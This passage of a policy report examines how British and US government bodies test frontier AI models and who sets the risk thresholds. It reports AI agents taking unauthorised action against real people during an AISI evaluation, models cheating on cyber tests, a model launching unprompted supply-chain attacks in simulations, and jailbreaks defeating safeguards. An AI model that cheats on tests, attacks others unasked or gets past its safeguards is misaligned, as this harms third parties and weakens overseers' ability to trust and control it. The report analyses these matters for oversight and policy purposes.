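The tiers are a decision rule only for how much more testing AISI does. The trigger for Tier 2 is relative to earlier models, so a series of small improvements could add up to a dangerous ability without any single model standing out. A fixed threshold would catch the first model to cross it. Another weakness, which AISI acknowledged, is that the quick tests might miss something the slower ones would find.

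AISI tries to settle its methods before it sees a model. It documents and reviews its planned experiments, a draft of the results report and the kinds of headline claim it expects to make. This makes it harder to choose an analysis later because its results are flattering or alarming. These documents would also be a natural place to record a pass mark.

Good elicitation depends on the developer's cooperation. AISI says it needs a version of the model without the usual refusals, the ability to train the model further, and technical discussions with the company's testers. It also wants the company's internal results to calibrate its tests. When AISI spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions around one model, the model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. A tester with less time or poorer access could therefore report a lower ability for the same model.

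### What AISI built, borrowed and passed on

AISI built Inspect, the software in which it writes and runs its tests, and released the code in April 2024 for anyone to use. Inspect can give a model tools, run long tasks and mark the answers. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AI safety non-profits around the world have adopted AISI's tools. In June 2026, AISI published a playbook with more of its code so that other organisations could build a similar testing platform.

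AISI also built its cyber ranges, simulated networks for a model to attack, and by May 2025 it had more than 80 automated cyber tests. Its early work relied more on outsiders. According to AISI, before the Bletchley summit the security firm Trail of Bits broke a cyberattack into separate tasks and scored models on each, and METR contributed a demonstration of an AI agent attempting to steal a student's login details. AISI later used METR's method of measuring progress by the length of task a model can complete. METR is independent of AI developers, so in these cases AISI drew on outside expertise without adopting a developer's standard.

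AISI and the developers have both influenced each other's methods. AISI published AgentHarm, a test of whether AI agents refuse harmful tasks, and says that OpenAI and Anthropic have cited it. It also says that company safety teams adopt its principles for testing safeguards. However, a citation shows only that a company knew of the test, and AISI has an interest in describing its work as influential. AISI depends on the companies most clearly for risk thresholds.

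### Claude Mythos and the 32-step attack

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI tested it first on capture-the-flag challenges. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

Each challenge tests one skill, but a real attacker has to combine many. AISI therefore built the 32-step network attack, called "The Last Ones", which runs from reconnaissance to full control. It estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. Across ten attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Counting steps shows how close a model is to completing the attack, even before any model has done so.

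The model could not finish AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the result did not show whether it could attack the equipment. AISI tested a newer version a month later. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that this version did better on "The Last Ones" and also finished "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts.

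The rise from three completions of "The Last Ones" in ten attempts to six in ten is weak evidence of improvement by itself. If the two versions were equally capable and had nine successes between them in twenty attempts, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about 37% of the time. The success on "Cooling Tower" makes a real improvement more likely. Such scores also call for caution because AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that cheats may pass a challenge without having the skill the challenge was meant to measure.

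AISI concluded from its April tests that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access to them. The test ranges had no human defenders, lacked common defensive software and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. AISI planned to build harder ranges with active defences. It did not say whether Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release.

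### Similar results, different release decisions

Anthropic's public position was more alarming than AISI's. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the company considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth over $100 million to secure critical software. Shah reports that Anthropic also called the model too powerful for general release. Some sceptics thought the company was exaggerating.

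The two accounts are compatible, because Anthropic was worried about flaws in the world's most critical software, while AISI had measured attacks on a small practice network. But AISI's evidence supports only part of Anthropic's claim. Under regulatory capture, we would expect the reverse, with the company playing down a danger and the state overlooking it. A company can also gain from having its model seen as uniquely powerful, and independent tests are useful for checking that kind of claim too.

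AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its ranges from start to finish. GPT-5.5 completed the range twice and the first version of Mythos Preview completed it three times, but there were too few attempts to distinguish the two results. AISI could not use the range to fully check OpenAI's classification of GPT-5.5 as High, because one way to qualify as High involves "reasonably hardened" targets and the range had no active defenders.

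Two companies had similar results from the same government test, but one launched its model and the other held its model back from general release. Both decisions may have been reasonable, because the companies could have had different safeguards and different evidence from their own tests. AISI had not published a rule that either decision could have broken. Anterola and colleagues later proposed a minimum threshold that would turn AISI's test into such a rule, but AISI had not done this itself.

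### When the tests themselves caused harm

AISI has rules for its own conduct, which it had to tighten in summer 2026 after an incident during a routine cyber evaluation. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. AISI had given AI agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters to see what an attacker might achieve. It had run one challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

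AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests and set three conditions for restarting them: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs evaluations. By 1 October it had made these changes and could resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A decision rule for a model's release would similarly set out in advance what has to change before the release can go ahead.

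The incident also showed that a threshold based on a model's capability to carry out an attack does not account for whether the model will do so without being asked. AISI followed up with simulations in September. It reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in these simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

### Testing safeguards against company policies

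AISI also tests how hard it is to get past the protections that companies add to their models. Its experts pose as attackers and try to get answers that the companies forbid. By the end of 2025, for every system it had tested, AISI had found a method that worked across many kinds of harmful request. The time needed varied widely. For two models released six months apart, finding such a method for biological misuse took ten minutes for one and more than seven hours for the other.

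AISI wrote the attacks, but in these tests the company's policy defines what counts as a forbidden answer, so a permissive company would face an easier standard than a strict one. The results still help developers find and fix weaknesses, and AISI can compare how much effort it takes to get past different models' safeguards. It has not published how much effort a safeguard should require to be good enough. Seven hours of work might stop most novices but would be a small obstacle to a determined group.

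### Who decides what a result means

AISI has been consistent about the limits of its role. In February 2024, it repeated the founding paper's position that it neither regulates developers nor certifies models. That October, it said the science was "too nascent" for independent tests to serve as certification. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) said that AISI was still not seeking to impose requirements on developers, but that it hoped best practice worked out with industry might later inform formal standards.

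There is a good case for this caution, because a certificate based on weak tests could give people false confidence and a pass mark can go out of date quickly. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have already saturated AISI's test environment, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Voluntary testing can also change what companies do. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, which gives developers a chance to fix them. AISI might have found fewer if companies had feared that cooperating could block a launch.

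Even when the science is uncertain, the developer in Britain must decide whether to release a model or hold it back. After an AISI test, the developer decides which threshold to compare the result with, whether its safeguards are sufficient and whether to delay release. It also controls whether AISI sees the next model, because AISI has no legal power to compel access, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. It wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept.

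AISI has become more worried. In November 2026, it wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI capabilities could advance faster than "the ability to oversee and control them", though it remained highly uncertain (transcript in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). It also told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

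Burnham responded with four principles. One is that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing risks effectively. He suggested that these experts might work inside the companies. That would give them better access than AISI has now, but they would still need a standard for judging effectiveness, and the only detailed public ones would be the companies' own.

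## Testing and guidance by the US Commerce Department

CAISI took few of its early tests from AI developers, but its guidance on misuse left developers to decide how much risk to accept. CAISI could therefore measure a model without using the company's definitions, while the company's own rules still determined what happened in response to the result.

### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

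CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) when it signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. The agreements gave it access to models before release. OpenAI also belonged to the institute's supporting consortium, along with Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. In the interview *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models* (Frazier, Knight and Patja, 2025), Knight, a former senior policy adviser at the institute, said its early priorities were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and the use of AI to develop other AI.

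In late 2024, CAISI and Britain's AISI tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1. Each institute ran its own tests, and both shared their first findings with the developer before release. They tested both models on biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. They also tested Claude's safeguards using jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. The table shows where the tasks in the Claude test came from, according to US AISI and UK AISI (2024).

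| Domain | CAISI's tasks | AISI's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Multiple-choice questions from the public benchmark LAB-Bench | Findings not published |
| Cyberattacks | 40 challenges from the public benchmark Cybench | 47 challenges, 15 of them public and 32 private |
| Software and AI development | 9 tasks from the public benchmark MLAgentBench | 14 groups of tasks, just over half adapted from METR |
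| Safeguards | The public benchmark HarmBench and public jailbreaks | Public and private jailbreaks |

Anthropic is not among these sources. Researchers at Stanford University built Cybench from professional-level hacking competitions, and AISI's own staff and outside experts created its private challenges. METR is a non-profit but isn't wholly separate from the companies. Developers give it early access to models and credits for computing power, according to Hatheway (2026) in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*.

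CAISI did borrow one method from a developer, for scoring. Each MLAgentBench task asks an AI agent to improve a machine-learning program, but the tasks measure success in different units. CAISI put them on one scale:

Normalised score = (agent's result − starting result) ÷ (best human result − starting result)

If the starting program labels 60% of images correctly, the best human entry 90% and the agent's version 75%, the agent scores 50%. CAISI set scores below zero to zero and scores above 100% to 100%, so the scale could not show an agent beating the best human. CAISI wrote in a footnote that an OpenAI version of the benchmark had inspired this procedure, though CAISI implemented it independently. This is a minor case of a government tester adopting a developer's method, because OpenAI's scale does not define how high a score has to be before a model is dangerous.

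Outsiders can trace that borrowing only because CAISI published a long technical report. The short public summary, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, omits the footnote. It describes AISI's software and reasoning tasks as "privately developed", without mentioning that METR wrote many of them.

### Comparisons without a pass mark

The institutes judged each model mainly against other models. They compared the upgraded Claude with its earlier version and with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. They compared o1 with those three models and the upgraded Claude. The figures below come from their report on Claude, from US AISI and UK AISI (2024) on o1, and from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. In the cyber tests, a model passed a challenge if it succeeded in at least one of ten attempts.

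| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best reference model | o1 | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, Cybench | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| AISI, cyber tasks for technical non-experts | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| AISI, cyber tasks for apprentices | 36% | 29% | 46% or 36% | 46% |
| CAISI, improving machine-learning programs | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| AISI, software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |

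Some of these gaps are small. AISI's Claude test had 14 apprentice-level tasks, so 36% against 29% means five solved tasks against four. On Cybench, Claude solved 13 challenges and the best reference model solved 14. The o1 result is better evidence of a real difference, since o1 solved 18 challenges, including every one that any reference model had solved and three in cryptography that none of them had.

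Two official documents give different figures for o1 at apprentice level. The institutes' technical report gives 46%, level with the best reference model, while NIST's summary gives 36%, ten points below that model. The difference had no consequences in 2024, but with a pass mark of 40% it would have determined whether o1 passed.

Comparing a new model with released ones is sensible because a model that does no better than those people have used for months probably adds little danger, provided that the older models were safe enough. The institutes also tuned their prompts and tools to Claude when they tested it, which made them less likely to miss a jump in its ability. The weakness, as with AISI's tiers, is that the reference point moves. The upgraded Claude, tested in October, was one of the reference models for o1 in December.

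AISI came closest to a fixed standard with its difficulty scale for cyber tasks. Its reviewers rated each task by the skill a person would need, from technical non-expert through apprentice, practitioner and expert to a well-resourced nation state. A government could use this scale to say that any model able to do practitioner-level tasks needs stronger safeguards. Neither institute set such a threshold, and they wrote that their results did not indicate whether a model was safe or appropriate for release.

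In its documentation for o1, OpenAI (2024) wrote that it could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below on its own risk scale after mitigations, and could develop further only those that scored "high" or below. This rule would have been hard to apply to the government results, because the institutes tested a version of o1 without its full set of mitigations. That version had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. Institute staff adapted their software to help it recover from errors, but warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher. A developer can therefore affect the results of a government test through the version it supplies, even if it has no say in the tasks.

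CAISI's biology questions covered practical research, such as reading DNA sequences and fixing laboratory protocols, and left out knowledge of weapons. Claude did significantly worse than human experts on three of the five question sets, about as well on one, and slightly better on DNA and protein sequences when it had suitable software. These results could not show whether Claude had crossed Anthropic's threshold for helping novices. The institutes suggested that studies of people working in a laboratory with AI assistance would be more informative.

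The government contributed some expertise of its own. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of o1's attempts at the cyber challenges and gave opinions on how realistic the tasks were. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

### Guidance that leaves risk tolerance to developers

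CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. In January 2025, it released a second draft of its voluntary guidance for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (US AISI, 2025), also known as NIST AI 800-1. NIST took comments on the draft until 15 March (NIST, 2025). The guidance applies mainly to the company that first builds a model, because that company knows most about the model's design and controls how others first get access to it.

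CAISI asks the developer to start assessing misuse risk before training a model. The developer lists the people who might misuse the model, the tasks they would have to complete, and the harm that could follow. It estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be, counting only the risk the model adds beyond existing tools. It then plans which safeguards each dangerous capability would require, tests the finished model, and estimates the remaining risk.

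The developer then compares the remaining risk with its own tolerance. CAISI recommends a margin of safety, larger for severe or uncertain risks, but does not say how large. It asks the developer to record why a release was "within the organization's risk tolerances". If the developer cannot manage the risk adequately, it should decide whether to change or delay the release. The government has named the main hazards, but the company writes the threshold and the decision rule. The draft thus relied on a figure for tolerable risk, which Stelling and colleagues later found in no company's framework.

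CAISI is more specific about threat models and tests. In an appendix on chemical and biological weapons, it suggests three kinds of non-state attacker: an organised violent group, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. This range is wider than in Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, which concerns novices. CAISI also says government agencies can supply threat profiles because they hold sensitive information about real attackers.

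It advises that uplift studies use groups large enough to rule out a worrying effect. Participants should have as much time as a real attacker would, or a proportionally smaller task. Analysts should look at the best performers as well as the average, because a few very successful participants may represent a serious risk even if the average gain is modest. Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, four months later, was too small to rule out a worrying effect.

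CAISI describes a way to calculate how much a model adds to the risk from cyberattacks. If one task takes up 20% of an attacker's working time and a model automates it completely, each attack takes 80% as long, so the attacker can make 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many in the same period. If that type of crime cost $100 billion a year before, the model would add $25 billion a year. CAISI warns that the true figure could be lower, because each extra target may be harder to break into, or higher, because cheaper attacks may attract more criminals.

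The US government published a way to estimate added harm well before Anterola and colleagues proposed their similar formula in 2026, but CAISI gave no figure for how much added harm would be unacceptable.

### Company sources and industry comments

CAISI's endnotes show that it had read the companies' work. CAISI cites Anthropic's scaling policy when suggesting forecasts of how much a model might improve as people build better tools for it. It cites an OpenAI study of biological threats twice, once as an example of an uplift study and once on mapping a model's abilities along the path to an attack. It also cites a blog post critical of OpenAI's weapons tests. These passages concern methods, and CAISI does not endorse any company's threshold in them.

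The origin of the guidance's structure is harder to trace. Like a responsible scaling policy, the guidance asks developers to decide in advance which safeguards a capability will require. Knight recalled that Paul Christiano, who had helped shape such policies, joined the institute early on. He may have brought the idea, but the British government had already published it in 2023, and CAISI also drew on NIST's older work on risk management. The draft would probably look similar without him.

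CAISI defines the models it is concerned with in words that it attributes to President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order covered models that could make it easier to build or use weapons of mass destruction by "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts". This wording is close to the company thresholds about novices, and Anthropic's policy came out several weeks before the order, but the order has no distinctive detail that would suggest a company source. The word "substantially" is as vague as Anthropic's "significantly".

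Companies and campaigners could comment on the drafts, and several have claimed some influence. The AI Alliance, a coalition of technology companies and research institutions, says that NIST adopted many of its recommendations in the second draft. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, which campaigns for AI safety, also welcomed changes in line with its earlier feedback. Both groups had reason to present their comments as effective. If both are right, NIST moved the draft towards an industry coalition on some points and a safety group on others, which does not look much like regulatory capture.

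The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) asked CAISI to label practices as "aspirational" where technical guidance was lacking. A footnote in the second draft similarly says that where the science makes an objective hard to achieve in full, the recommended practices may serve mainly to make progress towards it. CAISI may have been responding to SIIA, but AISI had said much the same about the state of the science in October 2024. The footnote gives developers some room to fall short, which would matter more in a binding rule than in voluntary guidance.

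### Access agreements and tests of open models

In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to those with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hatheway. All the agreements are voluntary. Hatheway argues that CAISI's tests may be rigorous but are not independent of industry influence, and points out that CAISI describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government.

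The 2024 tests support only part of this criticism. CAISI chose public tasks that the developers had not written, and it published unfavorable results, including that jailbreaks defeated Claude's safeguards in most cases. The companies' influence was in deciding whether and when to give access, and to which version. Hatheway's own comparison with medicines suggests a larger problem. Drug companies run their own clinical trials, but the Food and Drug Administration sets the framework. CAISI ran the tests itself but left the companies to set the standard.

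More recent government testing has been less clearly separate from the companies' own work. OpenAI says that it worked with CAISI and AISI to red-team its safeguards against biological misuse and to test whole products for security problems, and that this led to improvements. Working together is a good way to find and fix flaws, since the company can explain its defences and repair them quickly. However, joint testing makes it harder for outsiders to tell who chose the attacks and who decided that a safeguard was good enough.

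A government does not need an agreement with the developer to test a model that anyone can download. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights are public, on several benchmarks, one of which covered fourteen languages. NIST explains that the aim was to learn how to run tests jointly, and that the institutes knew some of the benchmarks were already too easy. They therefore learned little about how dangerous the model was. CAISI can test open models from China or anywhere else in the same way, without asking the developer for access or accepting its deadline, but it then lacks the developer's help in drawing out the model's full ability.

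Even if CAISI were independent of developers, it could still be subject to political influence. In May 2026, the White House was considering a working group of executives and officials to design a pre-release review of new models, which intelligence and cybersecurity officials might oversee. By November, CAISI had become CAISSI, and its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

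## Thresholds set by the state: nuclear weapons knowledge and the US classified cyber benchmark

CAISI left developers to decide how much risk to accept, but other US agencies have written their own standards. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has defined which conversations about nuclear technology should worry an AI company. In June 2026, President Trump gave the National Security Agency (NSA) the lead role in deciding how capable a model must be at cyberattacks before the government asks to review it. Both agencies rely on classified knowledge, so it is hard for companies to write these standards themselves or for anyone else to check them.

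### Why the nuclear threat model came from the government

Anthropic could study biological risk with hired contractors and published research, but much of the knowledge needed to judge a model's answers about nuclear weapons is secret. Staff without security clearance may be unable to tell a working design from a wrong one, and the people who know may not be allowed to tell them. Even a list of the questions a weapon-builder would ask is sensitive, because it shows which steps matter.

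Anthropic therefore began working with NNSA in April 2024. NNSA staff spent a year red teaming Claude models in a secure environment, then listed indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that allowed them to share it with Anthropic, so the company could build with it without NNSA revealing its secrets.

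Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that labels conversations about nuclear topics as concerning or benign. Because Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations and NNSA had to protect classified information, they tested the classifier with invented prompts. NNSA supplied examples, Anthropic generated hundreds more and ran them through the classifier, and NNSA checked the labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process. It announced the result in August 2025, when the classifier was running on a limited share of Claude traffic, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

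### What the accuracy figures measure

Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the benign ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. The test set had more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

The classifier's only errors were missed harmful prompts. It missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts, which made up 3.8% of the whole test set, so about 73% of the set must have been harmful (3.8 ÷ 5.2). In a set of 300, it would have missed about 11 of 219 harmful prompts and labelled all 81 benign prompts correctly.

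Eighty-one correct labels are too few to show that false alarms are rare, because the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 4%. Even a much lower rate would matter in real use, where most people who discuss nuclear topics are harmless. Suppose that one nuclear conversation in a thousand is dangerous and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Among 100,000 such conversations, it would catch about 95 of the 100 dangerous ones but also flag 999 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in ten would be correct.

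After Anthropic deployed the classifier, it wrongly flagged some conversations about the news when events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught deliberately concerning prompts from Anthropic's own red teamers, who did not know it was running. This is better evidence than the results on invented prompts, because the red teamers were not writing prompts to test the classifier. But Anthropic gave no accuracy figure for real traffic, where it would be difficult to count the dangerous conversations that the classifier missed.

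NNSA wrote the threat model and checked the labels, while Anthropic built the classifier and decided how much traffic to monitor. AISI has used companies' risk thresholds, but here the company adopted the government's standard. That standard applies to conversations rather than models, so it doesn't determine how much nuclear knowledge would make a model too dangerous to release. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's scaling policy has no threshold for nuclear weapons either. NNSA's red teamers assessed Claude's proliferation risk, but Anthropic did not include their findings in its announcement.

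Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar safeguards with NNSA. It is unclear whether any have done so.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The government took on a larger role in cybersecurity. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to produce a cyber benchmark and a framework for reviewing models. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consulting role.

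Under section 3(a), the agencies must develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities and determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They can share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others. "Such a determination" could refer to setting the threshold, deciding whether a particular model has crossed it, or both.

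Section 3(b) requires the agencies to design a voluntary framework "with AI developers", which a company can use to ask whether a model it is developing counts as covered. If so, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The company and the government choose these partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences. Because the partners get early access, the wait before public release could be longer than 30 days.

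Section 3(c) rules out using any of this as authority for a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit.

| | Benchmark and threshold | Voluntary framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Federal agencies, with the NSA's director making the determination | The same agencies, "with AI developers" |
| What it decides | Which models count as covered | How and on what terms companies give access |
| Is it classified? | Yes | Not under the order |
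| Who outside government may see it | Developers and researchers, "as appropriate" | Companies that the White House chose to brief |

The order contains no rule for what should happen if the government finds a model too dangerous. Designation as a covered model leads only to an invitation to provide access. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology would not meet the definition of a covered model.

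Even so, a developer cannot change this threshold by revising its own policy, as it can with a company cyber threshold. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* welcomes the benchmark as a foundation on which a later government could build mandatory review, and considers it sturdier than Biden's 2023 order, which Trump had revoked.

Outsiders cannot be certain that the agencies wrote the threshold without borrowing from developers, because the text is secret and they cannot compare it with the companies' frameworks. Companies also had chances to influence the agencies' work. The Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly briefed leading developers before the order's release, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026). In July, *US in talks with AI companies over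 voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that talks with companies covered benchmarks as well as timelines and access. These reports don't show that a company wrote any part of the classified benchmark, but the agencies' threshold may be less separate from the jointly designed framework than it appears in the order.

### What is known about the August framework

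On 3 August, a White House official said that the framework had been ready by its 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had given feedback on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reported that the three companies had submitted edits in late July. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported on the day of the main industry briefing that these companies and Meta had yet to see the framework's details. Both accounts could be true if the companies had edited a draft but not seen the finished text. None of the reports identifies the changes the companies requested.

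Representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, attended a White House briefing on 4 August, according to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The attendees were still discussing whether to meet again to settle details, so it was unclear how final the framework's text was. A source told Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework.

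Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that companies without an invitation did not learn what was in the framework. Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026) reported that these generally included smaller and open-source developers. US allies were also unsure whether foreign governments could become trusted partners and get early access.

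Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from anonymous sources. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites them as saying that a model is covered if it is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release rather than early versions. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review, during which the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed access logs and limited employee access. Nolan took this to mean that a company's own staff might have to restrict their use of a model while the government examined it.

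This account of which models are covered is hard to reconcile with the executive order, under which a model becomes covered by crossing a threshold on a cyber benchmark. The framework's reported definition is broader because national security risks could include weapons, but narrower because it leaves out open models. The classified benchmark may supply the missing definitions. If it does not, officials could decide case by case which models are covered, and a company could find their decision hard to predict or challenge.

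Excluding open models also leaves out much of what worries Washington about China. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer, who said the framework was never going to suit models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. The framework depends on companies that want to stay on good terms with the US government. According to the title of Mitchell's Daily Signal article, *SCOOP* (2026), the administration was considering extending the framework to open models. But a voluntary review before release would still not give the government early access to a foreign model whose developer did not want to take part.

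The White House had not published the framework by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner listed unanswered questions, including which models the framework covers and who can read it (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, 2026).

### Voluntary review, with export controls in reserve

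In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026), Conner argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, forcing Anthropic to withdraw them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch in early July.

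These events are good evidence that a company takes a risk if it refuses a government request. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that companies have no real room to refuse once the White House considers a model a national security risk. The events are weaker evidence of how the new threshold works, because officials restricted Anthropic's models before 1 August, the agencies' deadline for producing the benchmark and the framework. The officials may have relied on early benchmark results, other tests or a broader judgement. Five Democratic senators asked the White House what standards it used to evaluate models and questioned the basis for the restrictions on Anthropic.

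In practice, US officials could keep a model from the public, but the government had not published the conditions under which they would do so. Britain has nearly the opposite arrangement, since AISI publishes many results but cannot stop a release.

It also complicates the case for regulatory capture. A government controlled by the largest developers would be unlikely to force one of them to withdraw its best models. But a government with unpublished rules can still favor one company over another. Conner worries about this, and points to the administration's wider dispute with Anthropic, including the Defense Department's attempt to designate the company a supply chain risk. He concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. Without a published standard, it is hard to tell whether a restriction is justified or meant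 as punishment.

### One agency as author and judge

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu reads section 3 as having the NSA's director both set the standard and decide whether a model meets it. She objects that nobody outside the process has both the role and the expertise to catch mistakes. For example, a benchmark that was too easy could make many ordinary models look dangerous, and the people deciding which models to designate would answer to the official who had approved it. The NSA also conducts cyber operations, so it has its own interest in early access to capable models.

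Liu proposes that federally funded research and development centres act as independent assessors. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, do long-term research for the government. Several have worked on AI and cybersecurity and already have secure facilities. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do under FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving the security of cloud services.

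The proposal would make it easier to find technical errors without publishing the benchmark. It would take more time, which matters if a company offers access for only 30 days, although Liu considers the delay manageable because the centres already work under Defense Department contracts. The centres would be well protected from pressure by AI companies but less so from pressure by the government, because those contracts limit their independence. The NSA is part of the same department, so a centre might hesitate to tell an important customer that its benchmark was wrong.

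Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. The order has no such criteria, yet these partners will get some of the most capable models before their competitors do. Publishing the criteria would reveal little about how the NSA tests for cyberattack capability, so there is less reason to keep them secret.

### The argument over secrecy

On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the coalition, which included the progressive Center for American Progress and the conservative Americans for Prosperity. The signatories argued that the public needs to know the terms on which the government reviews such powerful technology, and that Congress needs the framework while it considers legislation. They also warned that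 sharing the framework only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models.

This warning holds whether or not the large companies wrote the rules. A company that has read the framework can plan a launch around the review, while one that has not must decide whether to take part without knowing the terms. In *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*, Stan (2026) also describes the secrecy as an advantage for incumbents. Nolan reports that open-source developers also worry that customers may prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. However, the framework excludes open models, so their developers avoid a review, and many companies with less advanced models will probably fall outside it anyway. The disadvantage may therefore be greatest for a company that is close to the frontier but has not seen the framework.

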